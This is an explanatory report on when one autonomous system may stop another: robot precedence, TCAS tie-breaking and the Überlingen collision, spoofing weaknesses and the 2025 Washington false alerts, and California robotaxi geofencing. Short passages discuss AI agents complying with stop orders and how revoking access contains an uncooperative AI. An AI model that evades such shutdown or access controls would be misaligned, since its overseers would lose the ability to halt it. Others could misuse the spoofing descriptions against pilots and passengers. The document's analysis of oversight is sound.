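# When one AI system should be allowed to interrupt or disable another

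## What it means for one system to stop another

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Many still work in a space that one owner controls, such as an automated warehouse, but others now share corridors, roads, airspace, exchanges and computer networks with systems that work for somebody else. In these shared spaces, one system sometimes has to make another give way, pause or shut down. Some fields have had rules for this for decades, while others have almost none.

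Two delivery robots from rival courier firms might meet in a hospital corridor too narrow for both. One carries lunches, the other blood samples, and neither can get through until the other backs up. Standoffs like this already happen on pavements. The journalist Frank Landymore described two delivery robots face to face while emergency workers attended to a man nearby, in *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*.

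A system's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, so the two robots in the corridor have different principals. An override is any act by which one system changes or ends what another is doing, such as making the lunch robot back up or cutting its power. Sometimes the matter is settled by precedence, a rule fixed in advance for which of two systems gives way, such as samples going before lunches. Interrupting a system pauses it in a way that lets it resume, while disabling it ends its ability to act until someone restores it. A stop order is a message or command that requires a system or its operator to pause the system or shut it down. The holder is the party with the right to issue the order, and the trigger is the evidence or event that gives the holder that right.

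A decision about whether to stop a system can go wrong in two ways. A false stop halts a system that was doing no harm, as when the sample robot's firm shuts down the lunch robot because a dropped tray looked like a collision on camera. A missed stop is a failure to halt a system that is doing harm, as when the lunch robot is running over people's feet and nobody halts it. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, because acting on weaker evidence catches more real trouble but also causes more false stops.

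### Why it matters whose system it is

If one company owned both robots, the standoff would be a bug. Engineers would change the routing software, and the company would benefit whichever robot backed up. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls such failures miscoordination, meaning that the systems have the same goal but still fail to cooperate. It reserves "conflict" for failures between systems with different goals.

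When the two robots have different owners, there may be no bug in either. The lunch robot is delivering lunch on time and the sample robot is also doing its job, so an engineer who inspected either machine would pass it. The survey concludes more generally that AI systems can each serve their own users faithfully and still come into conflict if the users' interests diverge. Its example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which suits the user but gives everyone else in town reason to complain.

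When one firm's system overrides another firm's robot, the robot's owner loses a few minutes if the robot has to back up, and a disabled robot is out of use until somebody restores it. The first firm needs to justify that loss, whereas it needs no such justification to repair its own equipment.

Systems with different owners do not always conflict, though. Two driverless cars on the same road serve different people, but a crash would harm both far more than either could gain by pushing ahead, so the survey treats their goals as nearly identical. Rivals can agree fairly easily on who goes first when an accident would be worse for everyone than waiting, but they have much less reason to agree when the stop itself causes the harm.

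The US Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.4 Agent and Principal* defines an agent as a person who performs services for another person, the principal, and is subject to the principal's control or right to control. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) add two features of agency law that they think computer scientists have neglected. A human agent owes loyalty to the principal, and outsiders who deal with the agent have an interest in knowing who the principal is.

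In AI, "agent" is used more loosely to mean an AI system that acts through tools, accounts or machinery with little human involvement. Such a system cannot consent to serve anyone or pay damages, and Riedl and Desai warn against treating it as equivalent to a human agent. Two points about human agents still apply. If the right to control an agent makes someone its principal, a stranger who stops the robot is exercising control that belongs to somebody else. And if a robot blocks a corridor and doesn't carry its owner's name, the other firm has nobody to call.

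Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, distinguishes Claude's principals from other parties, including other AI agents. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply, though it may say that it disagrees. Claude should be courteous, within reason, to an AI agent that negotiates for another person, but does not have to follow that agent's instructions.

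Refusing to stop at a stranger's request is a sensible default, since otherwise any competitor could halt Claude by asking. The power to stop a stranger's agent therefore has to come from a rule that both owners accepted beforehand, from control over something the agent needs, or from law.

### Four kinds of override

In the mildest case, one system stops another because a shared rule requires the other to yield. Starship, which runs delivery robots on public pavements, tells pedestrians that on a narrow pavement its robot will reverse and move out of the way. This works with people, but two robots following the same rule would both back out and leave the path empty. A rule between machines therefore has to treat the two differently. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) raises the options of giving priority to the robot that arrives first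 or to the one with the more important cargo. Ranking by cargo makes more sense in a hospital, but it would reward a logistics company for programming its robots to exaggerate their priority. A traffic authority would need a way to check that a robot which signals that it is carrying medicine really is.

The two sides also need to follow the same rule. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, researchers trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on conventions under which they pull to the left. When paired, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is weak by today's standards, but they failed because their rules, each sound on its own, conflicted. A more skilled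 driver with a mismatched rule would also block the emergency vehicle, unless the two vehicles could confer first.

A stronger kind of override is for one system to pause another. Open software for this exists in buildings where robots from several makers share lifts and doors. The Open Source Robotics Foundation's *RMF Core Overview* describes one such set of tools. Each fleet has a manager, a program that directs its robots and reports their planned routes to a common schedule. When the schedule shows that two routes are about to clash, the managers submit the routes they would prefer and routes that would accommodate the others. A third-party judge, which is software installed by the firm integrating the building's systems, then picks among the proposals. A fleet with an emergency can post a clash on purpose to force a negotiation, and the integrator can build the judge to always favour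 the urgent task.

All of that is still precedence, with some bargaining. Interruption begins at what OSRF calls the "traffic light" level, where the shared system can pause and resume each robot directly. An owner who accepts this gives up a little control to use the corridor. Refusing affects others, because a fleet that shares nothing will probably cause deadlocks, and a shared space can accommodate at most one fleet that reports its position but takes no commands.

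Disabling goes further, because the stopped system cannot resume until someone restores it. Software is often disabled by revoking the keys, certificates or accounts it needs in order to act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why revocation works even on an uncooperative AI. To send an email, a language model only produces a request, and an ordinary program that holds the email account does the sending. If the account is closed, no email goes out, whatever the model writes.

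The hospital might stop the lunch robot in the corridor by cancelling its door pass, or the rival firm might stop it by jamming its radio. The hospital would be withdrawing access to its own doors, while the rival would be interfering with a machine it has no right to touch. Much of the argument about disabling other people's systems depends on which of these is happening.

The last kind is a halt that a third party imposes on everyone at once. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration immediately barred the aircraft from American airspace, though planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. A regulator has no competing airline to favour, which removes one motive for abuse. But a general halt also stops systems that were doing no harm, and American courts have sometimes objected to that. When the Interior Department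 suspended deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a district court blocked the order and faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect.

### Stopping is not automatically safe

Stopping a machine can cause harm, so it isn't always the safe choice for a holder in doubt. An escalator's emergency button works at once, and the jolt can throw riders down the steps. For ordinary halts, engineers use a "glide stop" that brings the stairs gently to rest within 60 inches. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and hurt people, and that it put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. People can also fail to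 use a button that is marked. Near Boston in February 2026, a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past a marked button, and he died ten days later.

A chemical plant is harder to stop safely, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Cutting the power can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order until it reaches a safe state, meaning that it endangers no one while stopped.

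Stopping a system does not always make it safe. In July 2013, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters shut off the engine's fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. But that engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed forty-seven people. The firefighters had a good reason to shut off the engine, but they didn't know it was keeping the train in place. Anyone who stops someone else's system runs the same risk, because the owner is usually the one who knows what depends on it.

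The European Union's AI Act borrows the idea of a safe state. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act doesn't say what counts as a safe state. The lunch robot would not be in one if it stood motionless in front of a fire door. Stopping a software agent may not be enough either, because tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent can keep running afterward. Anthropic justifies Claude's duty to pause partly by arguing that doing nothing is rarely harmful. That seems right for a model answering questions, but it is less convincing for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another.

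### What to ask of each case

Perez argues that a stop button is only the technical part of a legal and institutional arrangement, which Perez breaks into four questions. These questions, with a fifth added, work well for cases where one system stops another that has a different owner.

1. What can be stopped? This covers the point at which a halt takes effect, its speed and the damage it may do. Stopping one robot is different from stopping the server that directs the whole fleet, and halting an AI agent in one place may leave its work running in another.

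2. Who may stop it? The answer can depend on circumstances. On current British trains the passenger alarm applies the brakes when the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

3. On what evidence? Anyone can see a person caught in an escalator. A chemical plant relies on instruments and thresholds, which people can misread: at a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014 alarms sounded, the operators blamed a familiar minor fault, and four workers died in a gas release.

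4. Whose knowledge counts? Under California's refinery rules any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, while the qualified operator in charge may order one. Between rival firms this question is more awkward, because the party that first notices the harm is often the one suffering it, and may also profit from seeing a competitor stopped.

5. When may operation resume? Perez does not count this among the four, but finds that current AI rules almost entirely neglect it. Aviation does better. The order that grounded the 737 MAX set no date for its return, and each aircraft could fly again once its operator had completed a specified list of corrections. For an owner whose system a stranger has halted, a great deal hangs on this, since a pause with no condition for ending it is hard to tell apart from being disabled.

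Eight cases follow: aircraft on crossing paths, driverless cars, trading halts on exchanges, disabling programs on other people's computers, Hugging Face's defence against another company's agents, Amazon's exclusion of a customer's shopping agent, laws that would let governments order a shutdown, and experiments in which AI models receive stop orders. They range from fields with long experience of stopping other people's machines to disputes with hardly any settled rules. Together they cover all four kinds of override.

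## Aircraft that tell each other to climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate by radio which one climbs and which descends. This is a simple example of precedence: the aircraft may belong to airlines that have never dealt with each other, but everyone accepted the rule in advance.

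Interest in such a device dates from the 1950s, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) recounts that the US Congress ordered one in 1987, after two more collisions over California. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, required it on large airliners worldwide from 2003. TCAS is a last resort for when controllers on the ground have failed to keep aircraft at the normal separation of at least three miles, or 1,000 feet vertically.

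### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS sends out a radio query once a second. Every nearby aircraft with a working transponder, a radio that answers such queries automatically, replies, normally with its altitude. TCAS works out the distance from the time the reply takes to arrive. It then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, assuming both keep flying as they are. For two aircraft heading straight at each other, that time is the distance divided by the closing speed, so if they are six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, they have 30 seconds.

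The first warning, a traffic advisory, comes 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude. A recorded voice says "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots start looking. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, with a spoken command such as "climb, climb" and a display of how fast to climb or descend. The pilot should then switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

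TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting both and picking the one that leaves the larger vertical gap. Each projection assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute while the other aircraft continues as before. TCAS never advises a turn, because its antenna measures direction too roughly to determine whether left or right is safer.

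TCAS then selects the smallest manoeuvre that leaves enough room between the aircraft. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and needs to pass at least 400 feet from the other. To do so, the pilot only has to slow the descent to 500 feet per minute. If the gap then shrinks, TCAS can strengthen the advisory, for instance from "climb" to "increase climb".

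The pilots still make the final decision. TCAS has no information about storms, high ground, aircraft without transponders or what a controller has just said, which is a major reason regulators certified it only to advise. It also has to avoid unnecessary advisories, because pilots who get too many may start ignoring the real ones. In monitoring around Boston in 2005 and 2006, Kuchar and Drumm counted one resolution advisory for every 116 flight hours. Many of these advisories were unnecessary, involving aircraft whose pilots could probably see each other.

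### Why the lower number wins

Two aircraft on a collision course may both calculate that climbing is the better escape, and if both climb, they may still collide. TCAS breaks the tie with the Mode S address, a unique number in each aircraft's transponder.

Suppose a cargo jet has the address 4,200,117 and a passenger jet has 9,650,003, and both devices select "climb" at once. The devices exchange their choices over a data link and compare addresses. The cargo jet has the lower number, so its pilots continue to see "climb". The passenger jet's device switches to "descend". If the addresses were swapped, the passenger jet would climb instead.

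The number doesn't depend on which aircraft is carrying more people or was there first, and it doesn't need to. The aircraft may collide if both climb or both descend, but they will pass safely if one climbs and the other descends. It hardly matters to either crew which one climbs, since the crew that descends loses only a few hundred feet of altitude and can soon regain it.

An aircraft with a very low address will win nearly every tie for as long as it flies. Nobody objects, because winning brings no advantage, so an airline has no motive to fake a low number. The hospital robots would be harder to manage this way. The robot that backs up arrives late, so a rule based on serial numbers would give one firm an advantage. Cars at a junction present the same problem, because the driver who yields loses time.

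The two devices still need a rule, even though its content is arbitrary. If each tossed a coin, they would make the same choice half the time. Comparing two unique numbers always selects one device, and both can work out the result without negotiating, which helps when they have only fifteen seconds.

### When the controller says the opposite

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing near the city of Yaizu when its path crossed that of a DC-10 from the same airline. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, describes how the controller noticed the conflict late and ordered the 747 to descend, just as TCAS advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

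The 747's captain could see the other aircraft's vapour trail and believed the controller had taken all the traffic into account, so the 747 descended. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS and also descended. Both crews swerved at the last moment, and the jets passed an estimated 130 feet apart, though Fullbrook (2002) put the gap at 33 feet. The sudden movement injured 100 people on the 747 and threw a drinks cart through the cabin ceiling. Investigators calculated that if the 747 had obeyed its first advisory, it would have been at about 37,800 feet at the closest point, some 2,000 feet higher than it was.

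The Japanese investigators asked for international rules that would give collision-avoidance advisories priority over controllers' orders. By the time Fullbrook reported this, 71 people had died in Europe because of the same kind of conflict between an advisory and a controller's order.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

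| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins ordering the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew is already starting down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to increase its descent |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew radios that it is descending on a TCAS advisory, but the controller does not notice |
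| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, near the town of Überlingen |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot raised it again eight seconds before the impact, but the aircraft kept descending.

The Zurich controller was alone, covering two workstations and busy with a third aircraft, while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on the radar screen and the direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning two minutes before the collision, early enough for someone to act on it, but could not get through to Zurich by phone.

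The crews followed different rules. The Tupolev's operations manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the Boeing's crew treated the TCAS advisory as binding. The BFU found that the international regulations were incomplete and partly contradictory. Either rule might have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing, which had no order from him, would have stayed level, putting them about 1,100 feet apart vertically at the point where they collided.

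ICAO's amended rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory from the collision avoidance system even when a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would clearly endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

A controller can see traffic on radar that TCAS can't, but overruling TCAS is risky when both aircraft have it. Their advisories are paired, so a pilot who disobeys one flies towards an aircraft that is probably making the matching move. The controller at Überlingen did not know that either advisory existed. TCAS is also a backup for when the controller has already made a mistake, and giving the controller priority would make that backup depend on the person whose error it is meant to catch.

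### When a pilot does not comply

Pilots do not always follow the rule. In the Boston monitoring, only 13 per cent of responses to "climb" advisories were as quick and as strong as TCAS assumes. Another 63 per cent were in the right direction but slower or gentler, and in the other 24 per cent the aircraft moved the wrong way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that there was no danger, as the 747's captain had over Japan.

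TCAS could already reverse an advisory in mid-encounter, from "climb" to "descend" or vice versa. A reversal would probably have saved both aircraft at Überlingen, since the Tupolev was descending despite its advisory to climb and the Boeing's crew was following TCAS. According to Kuchar and Drumm, none came because only the aircraft with the lower address, the Tupolev, could start one. Its TCAS calculated as if the pilots were obeying the advisory and predicted that a climb would leave enough room, so it did not detect a need for a reversal until the final seconds.

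The tie-break had therefore given the decision to the aircraft whose crew was ignoring the system's instructions. That did no harm while both crews complied, but nobody had chosen the lower address as a sign of which aircraft was better placed to judge. Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have helped, because the software also blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these two were throughout.

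*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, describes and tests two changes proposed by European researchers. Under the first, TCAS now checks whether its own aircraft is moving as advised. If not, it predicts from the aircraft's actual motion instead of assuming that the pilot will comply. The second change relaxes the 100-foot limit. With both changes, TCAS would have issued reversals at Überlingen whichever aircraft had the lower address. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe and elsewhere, can reverse advisories in such cases.

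The improvement is modest. Zeitlin and colleagues simulated millions of encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In a model of European airspace where both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots complied, the number fell to 2 per cent of what it was without the system. When one pilot ignored the advisories, the figure was 23.1 per cent with the old software and 20.2 per cent with the new. The second pilot's compliance therefore prevented far more near-collisions than the new software did. The new software did much better in the situation it was designed for, cutting near-collisions by 46 per cent. It helped less at low altitude, where advisories come so late that TCAS has little time to detect that a pilot is disobeying.

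### What ACAS X changes

TCAS follows fixed rules and projects each aircraft along a single expected path. Its successor, ACAS X, weighs the different things the aircraft might do next by how likely they are, and chooses the advisory with the best expected result. According to FlightGlobal, this should help it handle unexpected manoeuvres and filter out advisories when the risk is low. Its versions include Xa for airliners, Xr for helicopters and Xo for special operations such as closely spaced parallel landings.

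ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) reports that in simulations ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 per cent compared with TCAS 7.1, and produced fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. Better prediction can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, so ACAS X does more than change TCAS's alarm threshold.

Aircraft with ACAS X will still meet aircraft with TCAS, so the two systems must coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends. ICAO accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 because the two work together. Airlines can therefore replace TCAS gradually, which also means that old equipment stays in use for years. By early 2026, American and European regulators had acted to allow ACAS X in commercial airspace, but a US bill calling for a plan to adopt it widely had not yet become law.

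The bill followed the collision of an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter near Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people. Neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa, as currently designed, would have told the jet's pilots to climb or descend. Both withhold resolution advisories close to the ground, partly because a "descend" command there could itself be fatal. In a simulation that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presented to investigators, a prototype of ACAS Xr would have given the helicopter's crew a traffic advisory 73 seconds before impact.

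### False aircraft and missing advisories

The messages that TCAS relies on carry no proof of who sent them. Its designers were worried about accidents, and they needed it to work with any aircraft, including ones with decades-old transponders. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) described wireless attacks on the system. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, followed with an advisory on 21 January 2025.

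The advisory covers two weaknesses. One lets an attacker make TCAS show an aircraft that isn't there, which can lead pilots to take unnecessary evasive action. The other lets an attacker posing as a ground station switch off the resolution advisories of an aircraft with an older transponder, according to *CVE-2024-11166* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, explains that ground stations were given a command for reducing sensitivity to cut nuisance alerts at certain airports, but the aircraft accepts this command from anyone who sends it.

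ACAS X or a newer transponder fixes the weakness that disables advisories, according to the official guidance in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025). The guidance offers no remedy for false aircraft. It describes both weaknesses as exploitable in a laboratory but unlikely to be exploited outside one. OPSGROUP found no sign that anyone had ever used the weakness that disables advisories.

The lesson of Überlingen is that pilots must obey an advisory at once, even against a controller's instructions. This makes false aircraft more dangerous, because an attacker who uses one to trigger an advisory can make an airliner climb or descend. Requiring pilots to check with the controller first would make the attack less effective, but it would also bring back the hesitation in the Tupolev's cockpit. A better remedy is for the equipment to authenticate the sender and reject false messages before the pilot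 hears anything.

### The Washington alerts of 1 March 2025

Less than six weeks after the CISA advisory, pilots landing at Washington National began to receive warnings about an aircraft that they could not see and that controllers did not have on radar. *Unknown Target*, a paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, reconstructs the events from radio recordings and the data that aircraft broadcast. Over about three hours, eight aircraft received resolution advisories and two more received only traffic advisories. The resolution advisories were to descend, and pilots reported receiving them at only about 1,200 feet. Three of the eight aircraft broke off their landings.

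Longo and colleagues argue that the cause was a signal from outside the aircraft. The affected jets came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021, so they are very unlikely to have all developed the same fault on the same morning. In 106 of 110 broadcast messages, the supposed intruder was at 2,300 feet. Its reported distances did not fit any single fixed position, so it appeared to move along with each jet. A real aeroplane that close would have been visible, and a drone would have had to keep pace with airliners while holding its altitude almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that the most likely source was a transmitter on the ground.

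The paper also calls the episode evidence of a cyberattack, but its case for this is much weaker. The data are evidence about where the signal came from, but not about whether anyone meant to disturb airliners. The paper itself notes that a counter-drone system, which detects or stops unwanted drones, could explain the same pattern.

Officials have mostly blamed such a system. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* records a hearing that March at which Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by improperly testing counter-drone technology, and that the FAA had warned them against using the radio band that TCAS uses. The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this when asked.

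The Secret Service denied involvement in the false alerts. In a statement quoted in FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*, it said it had not tested any drone system in the Washington region on 1 March. But on 14 April, two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote that the FAA had analysed radio signals and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. According to their letter, the agency had run the system outside the limits agreed with the FAA and had not told the FAA that it was switching the system on. They reported a total of ten resolution advisories during the first week of March, including some to Coast Guard aircraft.

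These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The question in the letter is whether the Secret Service was testing the system or responding to a possible drone, and a denial of testing would not rule out the second. Counter-drone interference is the better-supported explanation because the FAA measured the signals and its acting head publicly confirmed the cause. If that explanation is right, equipment meant to counter drones caused airliners to turn away.

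The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, opened an internal investigation. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had published an explanation. In July 2026, FAA researchers helped test counter-drone equipment at a range in Florida, using spectrum analysis to identify risks to airports and air traffic (FAA, 2026).

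Controllers on the day had no quick way to tell a fault from a false signal. Longo and colleagues propose a method that needs no new equipment, because aircraft already broadcast details of the supposed threat whenever TCAS issues a resolution advisory. They combined these reports, assumed a single stationary transmitter, and narrowed the source of the Washington alerts to about 4.3 square kilometres. Two encounters were enough, so investigators could have had a place to search within an hour of the first alert.

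## Driverless cars, rights of way and emergency zones

Giving way takes time on the road, unlike in the air, so a car's owner has a reason to want priority and perhaps to fake it. Driverless cars in service today mostly follow the right-of-way rules written for human drivers. Researchers have proposed ways for cars to decide by radio instead which one goes first, and California now lets emergency officials order a whole fleet out of an area.

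### Asking another car to make room

In manoeuvre coordination, each car broadcasts its planned trajectory for the next few seconds. To move into a gap that another car is about to fill, a car also broadcasts the path it would take if the other made room. The other car, which has the right of way, can accept and change its plan, or refuse, in which case the first car stays in its lane.

Traffic law still determines which car has the right of way, and the messages only allow that car to give it up. This is enough for a lane change, where a refusal causes a delay of a few seconds. It works less well for an ambulance, which needs other cars to move even if they would refuse.

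SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) is the first edition of J3186, a standard that defines the messages for these exchanges. Its European counterpart, ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), is a study in preparation for a standard. *A Survey on Decentralized Cooperative Maneuver Coordination* places maneuver coordination in a third phase of communication between cars, after warnings and the sharing of sensor data. In 2026 the technology is still mostly confined to research and trials.

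A request to another car is useless unless that car can receive it. A US proposal in the Federal Register (2017) would have required new cars to broadcast safety messages, but the regulator withdrew it in 2023.

### A junction that takes reservations

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed in the 2000s to replace traffic lights with a booking system. An approaching car sends its arrival time, speed and size to a computer at the junction, called the intersection manager. The manager divides the junction into small squares and simulates the car's path across them. If no other car has booked any of those squares for the same moment, the manager confirms the reservation. Otherwise it refuses, and the car has to slow down and apply again, because no car may enter without a reservation.

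The basic policy is first come, first served. Dresner and Stone also tested a policy for emergencies. While an ambulance is approaching, the manager gives new reservations only to vehicles in the ambulance's lane. This includes cars ahead of the ambulance, which would block it if they had to wait.

Suppose two cars and an ambulance approach from different directions, and all three need the middle of the junction from second 12 to second 14. Car A applies first, then car B, then the ambulance, which the manager has already detected. Each crossing takes two seconds.

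| Vehicle | First come, first served | Emergency policy |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 12–14 | 14–16 |
| Car B | 14–16 | 16–18 |
| Ambulance | 16–18 | 12–14 |

Under the emergency rule, the ambulance gets through four seconds sooner and each of the two cars two seconds later. The three vehicles wait six seconds in total under either policy, so the rule only changes how that time is divided among them. If the ambulance had to negotiate with the cars directly, it would need both to agree.

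A manager can impose a decision, but every car then depends on one computer and on whoever runs it. In *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving*, Correa, Alms and colleagues propose a compromise in which roadside equipment supports cars that still coordinate with each other.

Reservation-based junctions are still a research idea, partly because human drivers cannot book a slot and would still need lights. Many cities use a simpler form of emergency precedence called signal pre-emption. An approaching fire engine or ambulance transmits a request, and the traffic light turns green for it.

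### California's emergency zones

In these schemes, a vehicle requests a few seconds of priority at one spot, but a fire or a shooting may require keeping an entire street clear for hours. California passed a law for such cases in 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the detailed rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

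An official can now send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", which marks out an area that its driverless cars must leave or avoid. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes. It must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, through staff who can immobilise a car or have it moved. A manufacturer whose cars violate a zone may have its permit restricted or suspended.

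The order goes to the company that runs the fleet, which then instructs the cars. A fire captain therefore doesn't need the technical means to control every make of robotaxi, and the company can choose a safe way out for each car. But the two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its fleet. The geofencing clauses of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* set no deadline for the last car to leave.

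Many officials hold this power. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, lists emergency dispatchers, police officers and first responders, but the list is not exhaustive. They may use the power when a sudden, unexpected event demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. They may identify the area by street address, junction or coordinates, using any commonly available means of communication.

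The statute doesn't specify how a company should check that a message is genuine. Its closest provision gives the company 30 business days to supply the necessary information after an official gives notice of wanting to send geofencing messages. A company could use this set-up step to agree on a password or secure account with each agency, but the law doesn't require one.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. That may not help against a forged geofencing message, because the forgery would go to the company's office, and the company would then send its cars a genuine command. A rival could send such a forgery to clear a competitor's taxis from the streets around a stadium just as a concert ended.

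The DMV's first draft would have kept an emergency zone in force until the agency that requested it cleared it. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected that this would burden dispatchers and responders and contradicted the statute. Under the statute, the official sets a duration at the start, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and the zone expires unless the official extends it. The department changed its text to match the statute, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

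Zones should expire automatically by default, because an official who forgets to extend one will probably notice when robotaxis return. If zones instead lasted until cleared, an official might never notice having forgotten to clear one, and the company would lose business without having done anything wrong.

The geofencing provisions are weaker on record-keeping, because they do not require anyone to log who sent a message, why, or when the cars left. Manufacturers must report immobilised vehicles every month, including where and for how long each one stood and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Those reports would help identify a car that failed to leave a fire scene, but not an official who closed a street without good reason.

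The 30-second rule has a similar gap. SFMTA (2025) asked the DMV to collect monthly figures on how quickly companies answer emergency calls, and complained that the draft rules relied on companies to certify their own compliance. The adopted rules still require that certification. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech note that parts of the rules, such as requiring a two-way voice device in each car, may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design.

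### When the stopped car is the hazard

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, began stopping in the road, some in the middle of junctions.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up and cars waited in the street for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

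During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data cited by city officials, and people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Video showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. In at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching the company (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its hotline for first responders, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA.

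Each of these cars waited because it had no confirmation that moving was safe. That may be sensible for one car at one junction, but when hundreds do it together they block the streets that ambulances need. Nobody outside Waymo had ordered the cars to stop, but an order from someone with that power could block streets in the same way.

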